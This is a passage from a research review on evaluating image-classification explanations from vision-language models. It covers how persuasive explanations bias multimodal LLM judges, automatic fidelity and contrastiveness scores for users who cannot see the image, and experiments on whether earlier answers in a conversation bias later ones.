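The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they received an explanation. Gemini's rate rose from 61.5% to 67.7% with a plain justification. Its threshold moved by about the same amount with an empty explanation, so the explanation's content had little effect on the threshold. Luna's rate rose from 28.1% to 38.5%. Luna also got better at telling right answers from wrong ones with every kind of supporting explanation and with the empty one. The researchers don't explain why meaningless text helped.

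Explanations still misled both models slightly. In a further test with 120 questions about objects in everyday photographs, Luna rejected 75.0% of wrong answers without an explanation and 70.8% with a plain justification, while Gemini's rate fell from 92.5% to 90.8%. The average for the 12 judges in this test fell from 73.0% to 57.5%. It fell further, to 50.3%, when the researchers drew a red box around the object that the wrong answer named. The box showed where the object was but gave no reason to think it was the right answer.

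Being able to answer a question only partly protected the judges from being misled. Cai and colleagues also wrote deliberately wrong answers to 70 easy questions, which the judges themselves answered correctly 93.2% of the time. The judges rejected 84% of the wrong answers when they came without an explanation and 77% when they came with a persuasive one. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) distinguishes judges that misread the image from those that describe it correctly when asked directly but still favour a response that contradicts it because the reasoning sounds plausible.

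### Attempts to protect the judge

Cai and colleagues tried adding one sentence to the instructions of ten judges. The table shows the average results with persuasive explanations.

| Added instruction | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no explanation | 40.2% | 22.5% |
| None | 24.4% | 11.3% |
| Be conservative about accepting the answer | 30.4% | 14.3% |
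| Work out your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% |
| The explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 11.7% |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% |
| Summarise the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% |

The researchers report that the two best instructions increased the judges' rejection of wrong answers by 25% and 13%. These are relative gains, equal to 6.0 and 3.1 percentage points, whereas the explanations had lowered that rate by nearly 16 points. The effect varied greatly between models. The instruction to be conservative raised Gemma 3 12B's rejection of wrong answers from 25.8% to 48.5%, but also raised its rejection of right answers from 9.8% to 24.8%. The same instruction slightly lowered InternVL3.5 8B's rejection of wrong answers.

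The experiment may not have fairly tested the instruction to work out an answer first. The prompt allowed the judges to output only a letter, and the researchers had set their reasoning to the lowest available level, so the judges had little or no room to write their own answer. Asking the question in a separate prompt, before the judge receives the candidate answer, might work better.

In another test, six open models reasoned in writing before giving a verdict. Explanations still raised their ratings of wrong answers by 10 to 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 14 points without the reasoning. The judge in the experiment on formats was a reasoning model that Cai and colleagues didn't test. Its reasoning may have reduced this effect but probably didn't eliminate it.

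### What this means for comparing formats

Cai and colleagues measured how judges grade answers to visual questions, not explanations. A judge of explanation quality has to read the explanation, so its scores can't be compared with and without one. But checking an explanation for invented details also requires comparing text with an image. If coherent text makes a judge accept a wrong answer, it may also make the judge accept a wrong detail.

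Equal leniency towards every format would raise all the scores without affecting the comparison between formats. The three kinds of supporting explanation affected the judges very similarly, but they were all paragraphs of 80 to 100 words. A feature list offers much less argument, and axioms with almost no visual content resemble the empty explanation, so any leniency would probably favour prose. Feature lists' advantage over prose on invented details would then be even larger than measured, and part of prose's advantage over axioms on other criteria could be due to the judge's leniency.

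Judges may also be easier to mislead when they receive the answer and explanation together, as in the experiment on formats, where the judge received the model's full output. When Cai and colleagues combined the two into one response, explanations raised the six open judges' ratings of wrong answers by 20 to 23 points instead of about 14. Grading several things at once may reduce the problem. When the researchers told five judges to consider correctness, agreement with the image and explanation quality together, explanations reduced the judges' rejection of wrong answers by 8.3 points instead of 12.8.

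A judge can produce the link between discriminating explanations and correct labels by recognising the image and marking down explanations for wrong labels. Judges that accept 70% of explained wrong answers can't do this very often, but they still rejected about 77% of those on easy questions. Most of the pictures in the experiment on formats were easy to classify, so the judge could probably recognise many of the wrong labels.

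Researchers could measure a judge's bias between formats by inserting the same false detail, such as white paws on a cat with dark ones, into a prose justification, a feature list, a set of rules and a set of axioms. If the judge missed the detail more often in prose, prose explanations would get unfairly high scores.

### Scores for people who can't see the image

*Believing without Seeing* describes a different approach for people who can't check an explanation against the picture, such as blind users asking a model about a photo they took. It breaks grading into small steps that produce two scores between 0 and 1, instead of asking one judge for an overall grade.

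The first is visual fidelity, the share of an explanation's visual details that are in the image. One model turns each detail into a yes-or-no question, such as "Does the cat have a long coat?", where "yes" confirms the detail. Another model answers the questions from the image, and the score is the share of "yes" answers. The second model never receives the explanation, so the explanation's argument can't influence the answers. Despite its name, visual fidelity measures whether an explanation is true of the image, not whether it reflects what decided the label.

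The other score, contrastiveness, measures how well an explanation supports the chosen answer over the alternatives. A program masks every mention of the candidate answers in the explanation. A model that judges whether one text follows from another then estimates the probability $p_j$ that the masked explanation implies each candidate $j$. If the model chose candidate 0, the score is

$$\frac{p_0}{\sum_j p_j}.$$

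In one example, a model said that a photograph showed noon, when the correct answer was afternoon. Its explanation mentioned a clock on a building but not the time on it, and claimed that the shadows showed the sun at its highest point. The explanation scored 0.50 for visual fidelity. It implied "noon" with a probability of 0.98 but also "afternoon" with a probability of 0.72, so its contrastiveness score was only 0.57.

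This formula handles combinations of features more sensibly than the scale for local discriminativeness, which rates whether each feature would identify the class by itself. In the cat example, "long coat" alone might imply "Ragdoll" and "Birman" equally, giving a score of 0.5. Adding "dark paws" would lower the probability of "Birman" and raise the score. But the model that computes contrastiveness isn't given any images, so the score depends on the information it already has about what the breeds look like.

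A poor explanation can get full marks on one of the two scores. "There is a cat" would do so for visual fidelity but gives no information about the breed, while an explanation full of invented breed features could do so for contrastiveness. The researchers therefore also multiplied the scores together, which gives a high result only when both are high.

### How well the scores work

Experts checked 210 of the generated questions and found that 95.2% matched the explanation and image, and that 95.0% of the answers were right. Two experts also rated 100 explanations. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For visual fidelity, kappa was 0.68 between the two experts, and 0.51 and 0.49 between each expert and the automatic score. For contrastiveness, it was 0.46 between the experts, and 0.44 and 0.39 between each expert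 and the score. The automatic score for contrastiveness therefore agreed with each expert almost as well as the experts agreed with each other, although the experts themselves agreed only moderately.

The researchers then tested whether the scores were higher for correct answers, using three models and 500 questions from each of three collections. On multiple-choice questions about everyday photographs, the product of the two scores averaged 0.30 higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. The difference was 0.13 on university-level questions and 0.06 on questions from blind and low-vision users.

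In that last group, the product was lower for GPT-4o's correct answers than for its wrong ones. The official answers seem to be part of the reason. An expert examined 20 of GPT-4o's answers that had been marked wrong and had high visual fidelity, and found 12 to be valid. In one case, the official answer was "tall buildings" and the model had answered "downtown Toronto". These questions also have no fixed list of answers, so a model had to generate the alternatives for the contrastiveness score, which depends on how plausible those alternatives are.

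In the user study, people read a question, a model's answer and its explanation without seeing the image, then decided whether the answer was correct. Each version of the study collected 300 judgements from 30 people for each of two image collections. On the everyday photographs, showing the product of the two scores raised people's accuracy by 11.1 percentage points compared with showing the explanation alone, and they believed incorrect answers 15.4 points less often. Randomly chosen scores helped less than any of the real ones.

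People did about as well when the researchers called the score "AI confidence" as when they described what it measured. For visual fidelity, a written account of which details had passed the check worked about as well as the number or slightly better, but for contrastiveness it worked worse. Readers seem to have used the scores mainly to estimate whether the answer was right, rather than to decide which parts of the explanation to doubt.

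If that is their purpose, a simpler estimate may sometimes be enough. For one of the models, LLaVA-1.5, the researchers also tested the probability the model assigned to the start of its answer. On everyday photographs, this probability was 0.25 higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, while the product of the two scores was 0.32 higher, but the probability matched the actual rate of correct answers more closely. On the university-level questions, the probability no longer reliably distinguished right answers from wrong ones, while the product still did slightly. Many commercial models don't reveal these probabilities, so users may have only the explanation to judge by.

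The study left out the answers of people who said they were unsure. Some of the gain in accuracy could therefore come from people declining to judge the hardest cases. The participants were also fluent English speakers recruited online, and the researchers call for more testing with blind and low-vision users.

These scores would need further checks before researchers could use them to compare explanation formats. The model that answers the yes-or-no questions was accurate on ordinary photographs, but models are much worse at details such as the shape of a bird's tail, so it might reject true statements about closely related species. The contrastiveness score also relies on a model that reads ordinary sentences. It might give a low score to a correct set of axioms because it can't interpret the symbols, so researchers would first have to translate the axioms into plain language.

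## Whether earlier answers pull later ones into line

Most of the experiments so far asked a model about one image at a time. A biologist with forty bird photographs might upload them one after another in the same conversation. By the tenth photograph, the context contains the model's labels and explanations for the first nine, which could influence its answer for the tenth.

Consistency bias is the tendency of a model's later answers or explanations to follow earlier ones in the same context more closely than the new image supports. Suppose a model has cited coats and dark paws to explain its breed labels for three cats, and the fourth cat's paws are hidden under its body. If the model lists "dark paws" again, it probably took that feature from its earlier answers. The label may still be right, so a test of accuracy alone could miss the effect.

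No published experiment seems to measure consistency bias in explanations of image classifications. The available evidence comes from related tasks, and some of it shows that earlier material in the context helps.

### Effects that look similar

Labelled examples are also meant to pull a model's later answers towards earlier ones. If the labelled photographs show that Ragdolls have long coats, the model should check the next cat's coat. A model's own correct answers can help in the same way, so a change in the next answer doesn't prove that the model is biased. Researchers can separate useful learning from bias by altering the earlier answers so that they no longer help with the new image, then checking whether the model still follows them.

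A model may also give the same answer whenever someone reruns a question. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, edited pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo or a fifth leg to a puma. Five models that had counted correctly in the original pictures averaged 17.05% accuracy on the edited ones, and about three quarters of their answers matched the familiar version. When the researchers ran each experiment five times, average accuracy varied by less than one percentage point. The models probably repeated their mistakes because of what they had learned in training, since a model can make the same mistake again without an earlier answer in its context.

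Finally, a model may favour a label because it is common or because of its place in the list. *MM-SystemOneBias* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3.8-27B changed 24.19% of its answers to multiple-choice questions about images when the options were reordered. Its accuracy fell by only 0.21%, because it gained nearly as many correct answers as it lost. A model that tends to pick the first option could label six cats in a row "Ragdoll" if that breed always came first, without any influence from its earlier answers. Shuffling the breed names for each cat and showing equal numbers of each breed would reveal such a bias.

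### Why the experiment on formats used one query per prompt

Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues put a single query image in each prompt for two reasons. One was statistical. The tests they used to compare formats assume independent trials, but answers in one conversation share the same labelled examples and the same history, so their errors tend to occur together. If answers come in groups of $m$ and any two in a group have a correlation of $r$, then $n$ answers carry about as much information as

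$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}$$

independent ones. With ten answers per conversation and a correlation of 0.2, 100 answers are worth only about 36.

The other reason was that accumulated context might introduce consistency biases unrelated to the format. The researchers considered this especially important for formats that require structured reasoning, such as if-then rules and axioms. Repeating a rule isn't necessarily a fault, because rules drawn from the same labelled photographs should hold for every new cat. It would be a problem if the model described the next cat in a way that made one of its existing rules apply. In the experiment on colour thresholds, the picture affected the rule instead.

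Because of this design, the experiment can't show how large any such effect is. A format that works well for a single image might do worse in a long conversation.

### How an earlier answer could affect the next one

The way language models generate text suggests how the influence could build up:

1. The model answers a question about the first cat with "Long coat; dark paws. Ragdoll." The software keeps this text in the context.
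2. The user uploads a second cat. Because the earlier answer comes before the new image, it can affect how the language model processes the image's tokens as well as what it writes afterwards.
3. The earlier answer serves as an example of the format, which makes another list of short phrases more likely.
4. It also makes the same vocabulary and features more likely. The model may write "coat" instead of "fur", then mention the paws when it would otherwise have mentioned the face.
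5. If the label comes last, a wrong feature can lead to a wrong label.
6. The second answer joins the first in the context, so the third cat follows two examples of the same pattern.

Users usually want the same format in each answer, and repeating the vocabulary makes explanations easier to compare. Repeating features from earlier answers does harm when the new image lacks them or when the model cites them in place of better evidence.

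Models can also rely on text in place of the picture. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, cut off models' direct access to an image while the models were answering. Losing access mattered less when the context already stated the required attributes in words. The text in their experiment described the same image, but an earlier explanation in a series describes a different cat, so a model would have to apply that description to the new image by mistake.

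### Altered histories in text-only tasks

Some of the clearest evidence that models follow their earlier answers comes from personality tests. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave seven language models 120 statements, such as "Love to daydream", and asked how accurately each statement described them. The models chose from five options, either with or without their earlier answers in the context.

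Keeping the earlier answers generally made the models more consistent. When the researchers changed the order of the options, GPT-4-Turbo gave the same response in all three versions for 45.0% of the statements without the earlier answers and 90.8% with them. But when they reworded the instructions, keeping the earlier answers lowered the figure from 52.5% to 32.5%. In a separate test of GPT-3.5-Turbo, they kept only the most recent questions and answers. The more of these they kept, the closer the model's responses came to those it gave with the full history, which suggests that earlier answers work as examples.

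The researchers then falsified the history by changing every earlier answer to option (c), "neither accurate nor inaccurate". The models had previously chosen this option only two or three times in 120. With the false history, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo chose it 30 to 35 times, while Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B switched to it completely.

This shows a strong pull, but the test differs from image classification because nothing in the prompt shows whether a language model loves to daydream, whereas a photograph provides evidence about a cat's breed. The false answers also all used the same letter, so the models may just have copied the most frequent letter. Varying the letters of the false answers would have tested this.

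Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used a task with correct answers. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. They replaced the models' earlier answers to control how many of those answers were wrong.

The more errors the earlier answers contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. The researchers scored only whether the model had correctly updated the previous total, so an earlier mistake didn't automatically make later answers wrong. Ordinary models with more than 200 billion parameters still showed the effect. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show it, even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning didn't refer to those answers.

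A model must use its previous answer to keep a running total, but not to classify a new picture of a cat. Earlier answers could therefore have a weaker effect on classification, particularly in models that reason about each image separately. The experiment also measured accuracy rather than explanations.

### False statements about the same image

In *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested whether a false description misleads a model that still has the image. They built 4,973 conversations in which a description of the image appeared as the model's own earlier reply and contained an error that implied a wrong answer to the next question. They also tried an accurate description and an irrelevant exchange. The table shows the accuracy of four of the models.

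| Model | Question alone | After a true description | After an irrelevant exchange | After a false description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 71.2 | 89.3 | 65.4 | 15.0 |
| CogVLM | 75.2 | 93.2 | 74.7 | 2.6 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 77.9 | 87.8 | 74.6 | 20.0 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 62.1 | 75.4 | 56.5 | 21.4 |

Losses were small after an irrelevant exchange, so a longer conversation wasn't the main problem. The models followed the text about the picture whether it was true or false. GPT-4V, the only closed model in the study, fell much less, from 60.5% to 52.0%, and sometimes corrected the false description.

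ChatGPT wrote the descriptions in these tests, but the researchers found a similar effect with models' own mistakes. In a preliminary study of GPT-4V and two open models, they selected questions that a model answered correctly when each question was asked on its own. When they asked the same questions after the model had described the image wrongly, more than 59% of the answers repeated the mistake.

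These results are most relevant to follow-up questions about a single photograph. If a model wrongly says that a cat has white paws and the user then asks for its breed, the mistake could easily lead the model to answer "Birman". When each photograph shows a different cat, an earlier explanation does not describe the new cat. Its influence is probably between that of the false description and the irrelevant exchange, because it concerns another animal but uses the same labels and features.

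All these models are old, but false text can still mislead newer ones. Li and colleagues tested five general-purpose models and eight decision models, which choose from a fixed set of answers and give a probability for each. They added wrong conclusions to the prompt, attributed to a user, a tool or a previous system. These turned an average of 43.3% of the general-purpose models' originally correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 20.1% for the decision models.

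For the decision models, the figure was 13.4% when the conclusion was attributed to a previous system, 17.2% when it was presented as a user's opinion and 29.1% when it was attributed to a tool. Of these sources, the previous system is the closest to a model's own earlier answer, although its conclusion still concerned the same task and images.

The researchers also tried false descriptions of the images. The decision models rejected 86.5% of the false claims when asked about each one separately, but made errors in 26.4% of cases when the same claims were added to the task. Their mistakes therefore didn't come only from failing to see what was in the picture. Telling the models to consider the image first lowered the error rate to 20.0%. A similar instruction had not helped LLaVA-1.5 in the study by Zhong and colleagues, where accuracy after a false description fell from 15.0% to 13.4%.

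### When earlier material helps

In *Read Together, Answer Apart*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) put up to 16 questions about one image in a single prompt. The 22 open models they tested read all the questions before answering them in order. The researchers compared each answer with the one the same model gave when asked that question alone.

Every model corrected some of its mistakes and spoiled some of its correct answers. The share of mistakes it corrected ranged from 15.4% to 29.8%, and the share of correct answers it spoiled ranged from 4.7% to 30.8%, with stronger models spoiling fewer. Overall accuracy changed by anything from a loss of 12.0 points to a gain of 6.3. The researchers also replaced the earlier questions with others of the same length:

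| Earlier questions | Mistakes corrected | Correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| About the same image | 22.3% | 14.4% |
| Arithmetic and word puzzles | 15.7% | 15.6% |
| About another image, which the model did not receive | 13.7% | 28.3% |

Earlier questions about the same image helped the models find the relevant part of the picture. Earlier questions about a different image turned about twice as many correct answers into wrong ones, which suggests that classifying a series of photographs in one prompt could cause errors. However, the models didn't receive the other images, which they would in a real series.

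Some of the errors came from the other questions rather than from earlier answers. The first question had no answers before it, yet 14 of the models together turned 127 correct answers to it into incorrect ones. When the researchers prevented the models from attending to the other questions while answering, the number fell to 61. A study of consistency bias must therefore separate the effect of earlier answers from that of the rest of the prompt.

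The closest existing experiment on image classification did this for labels. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models*, Jiang, Irvin and colleagues (2024) found that Gemini 1.5 Pro often classified images more accurately when one prompt contained up to 50 of them. To find out why, they added context in stages, using a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras and a set of satellite images. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to a prompt with a single image and no labelled examples.

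| Added before the query image | Animals | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|
| 49 unlabelled images of one class | +3.0 | −2.6 |
| 49 unlabelled images of various classes | +6.5 | +4.5 |
| The same varied images with the model's own labels | +12.0 | +7.2 |

The model had labelled the images one at a time, so some labels were wrong, but adding them still helped. Asking about 50 images at once gave accuracy similar to that in the last row. When the prompt also included many correctly labelled examples, large batches worked best on most collections, but a single query worked best on a chest X-ray collection and another satellite collection.

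These are the strongest results against assuming that earlier answers do harm. But they come from one 2024 model that gave no explanations, and the earlier labels may have made some individual answers worse even though the average improved. The researchers also didn't test altered labels, so the results don't show how far the model would have followed wrong ones.

Errors do build up when models generate images. *IMUG-Bench* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in conversations of two to six turns that mixed multiple-choice questions with requests to create or edit pictures. GPT-5 Image Mini's image score fell from 94.3 on the first turn to 54.8 on the sixth. Its score on text questions went from 73.8 to 77.2 over the same turns, and the other models' text scores showed no consistent decline either.

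An edited picture often has to build on the last one, so a mistake carries over directly. Image classification is more like the text questions, where scores stayed steady. However, those questions differed from turn to turn, and the researchers did not ask the same ones without the history, so the steady scores are only weak evidence that earlier answers did no harm.

Earlier examples can also have no effect on a model. Vo and colleagues gave models correctly labelled examples of edited pictures, such as pumas with five legs, but the models' counting did not improve because what they had learned in training outweighed the examples. Consistency bias may likewise be weak for familiar classes and stronger when neither the picture nor the model's training clearly favours one label.

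### An experiment that would isolate the effect

Researchers could test for consistency bias by asking a model to classify the same query image in four different contexts. Each prompt would contain the same labelled examples and ask for a list of visible features followed by a label.

| Condition | Added before the query image |
|---|---|
| Alone | Nothing |
| Images only | Ten other photographs, without answers |
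| Own answers | The same ten photographs, with the model's own feature lists and labels |
| Altered answers | The same ten photographs, with altered feature lists |

The model should produce its ten answers in separate conversations, so that they don't influence one another. The researchers could alter these answers by keeping the labels but replacing the features with others that are also true of those cats. For example, they could replace "dark paws" with "bushy tail" wherever the tail is visible.

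Comparing the first two conditions would show the effect of a longer prompt with more pictures. Adding the model's own answers would show whether those answers change the result, though some of that change could be useful learning. Comparing the model's own answers with the altered ones is the most informative test, because the images and labels stay the same and only the listed features differ. If the model mentions tails more often after the altered answers, those answers affected its choice of features.

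To compare two feature lists $A$ and $B$, the researchers could use the same overlap measure as in the experiment on film genres, shared items divided by all the items in either list:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

Suppose the altered answers list "long coat; bushy tail". When the model classifies the query cat alone, it lists "long coat; dark paws". The two lists share one of three distinct features, an overlap of 0.33. When the altered answers come first, the model lists "long coat; dark paws; bushy tail" for the same cat. This list shares two of three distinct features with the altered answers, an overlap of 0.67. The pull is measured by the increase of 0.33, which excludes the original overlap because many cats have long coats.

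The researchers should calculate the overlap once with the exact wording and once after treating phrases such as "long coat" and "long fur" as the same. If only the first figure rises, the earlier answers changed the model's vocabulary but not its choice of features.

Greater overlap isn't a mistake if the cat does have a bushy tail, so the test should include photographs in which the tail is out of frame. People who haven't read the model's answers could record which features are visible in each photograph. If the model listed "bushy tail" when the tail was hidden more often after the altered answers than after its own, that would be clear evidence of consistency bias.

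To test whether earlier labels also influence later answers, the researchers could change some of them, for example by relabelling every Birman in the history as a Ragdoll. They would need to shuffle the order of the breed names and vary which breed they relabel, so that a preference for one name doesn't look like consistency. Running the query twice without the history would show how much the answers vary when the context stays the same.

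Experiments that alter the history should count the labels that change in each direction as well as comparing average accuracy. Suppose the altered history makes correct labels wrong for 5% of the query images and wrong labels correct for 1%. Detecting that difference with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, would take about 290 query images, each with its own history. Including models that reason before answering would show whether the protection that Sinha and colleagues found extends to images.

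### What separate calls cost and gain

Until someone runs such a test, the simplest precaution is to classify each image in a separate call to the model, with no earlier answers in the context. One answer then can't affect the next, so the order of the images doesn't matter and the calls can run at the same time.

The main cost of classifying each image in a separate call is sending the labelled examples again every time. Jiang, Irvin and colleagues measured this for animal photographs with 810 labelled examples. Each image cost $1.84 and took 34.9 seconds in a separate call, compared with about 4 cents and 1.7 seconds in a batch of 50. Without labelled examples, the price per image was almost the same either way.

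If the labelled examples cost $s$ to process and each query costs $q$, a batch of $m$ images costs

$$\frac{s}{m}+q$$

per image. With twenty labelled examples, the largest number in the experiment on formats, the same prices imply about 5 cents per image for separate calls and half a cent in batches of 50. For a thousand images, that is roughly $50 against $5. These are 2024 prices for short answers, and explanations would add to both totals.

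The difference can be smaller in practice because, as Guo and colleagues note, software can store and reuse the calculations for the shared opening of several prompts. Uploading images one by one in a long conversation doesn't reduce computation as much as sending them in a batch, because without stored calculations the model must reprocess the whole conversation at every turn.

Learning what the other images look like helped Gemini 1.5 Pro, but a model can't do this in separate calls, and it may describe the same feature differently each time. A user who wants comparable explanations can list the features to report in every prompt, such as coat length and paw colour, and allow "not visible" as an answer. This makes the explanations uniform without giving the model an earlier cat's description to copy, although it influences which features the model mentions.

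If the images must stay in one conversation, removing the earlier answers may help. Sinha and colleagues found that removing history reduced the effect of past errors in ordinary models, but asking the models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem. Developers with access to a model's internals can also limit what it attends to. Guo and colleagues let 14 models read all the questions together but hid the other questions while the models answered each one. This raised average accuracy from 60.2% to 62.0%, slightly below the 62.8% achieved by asking each question alone.
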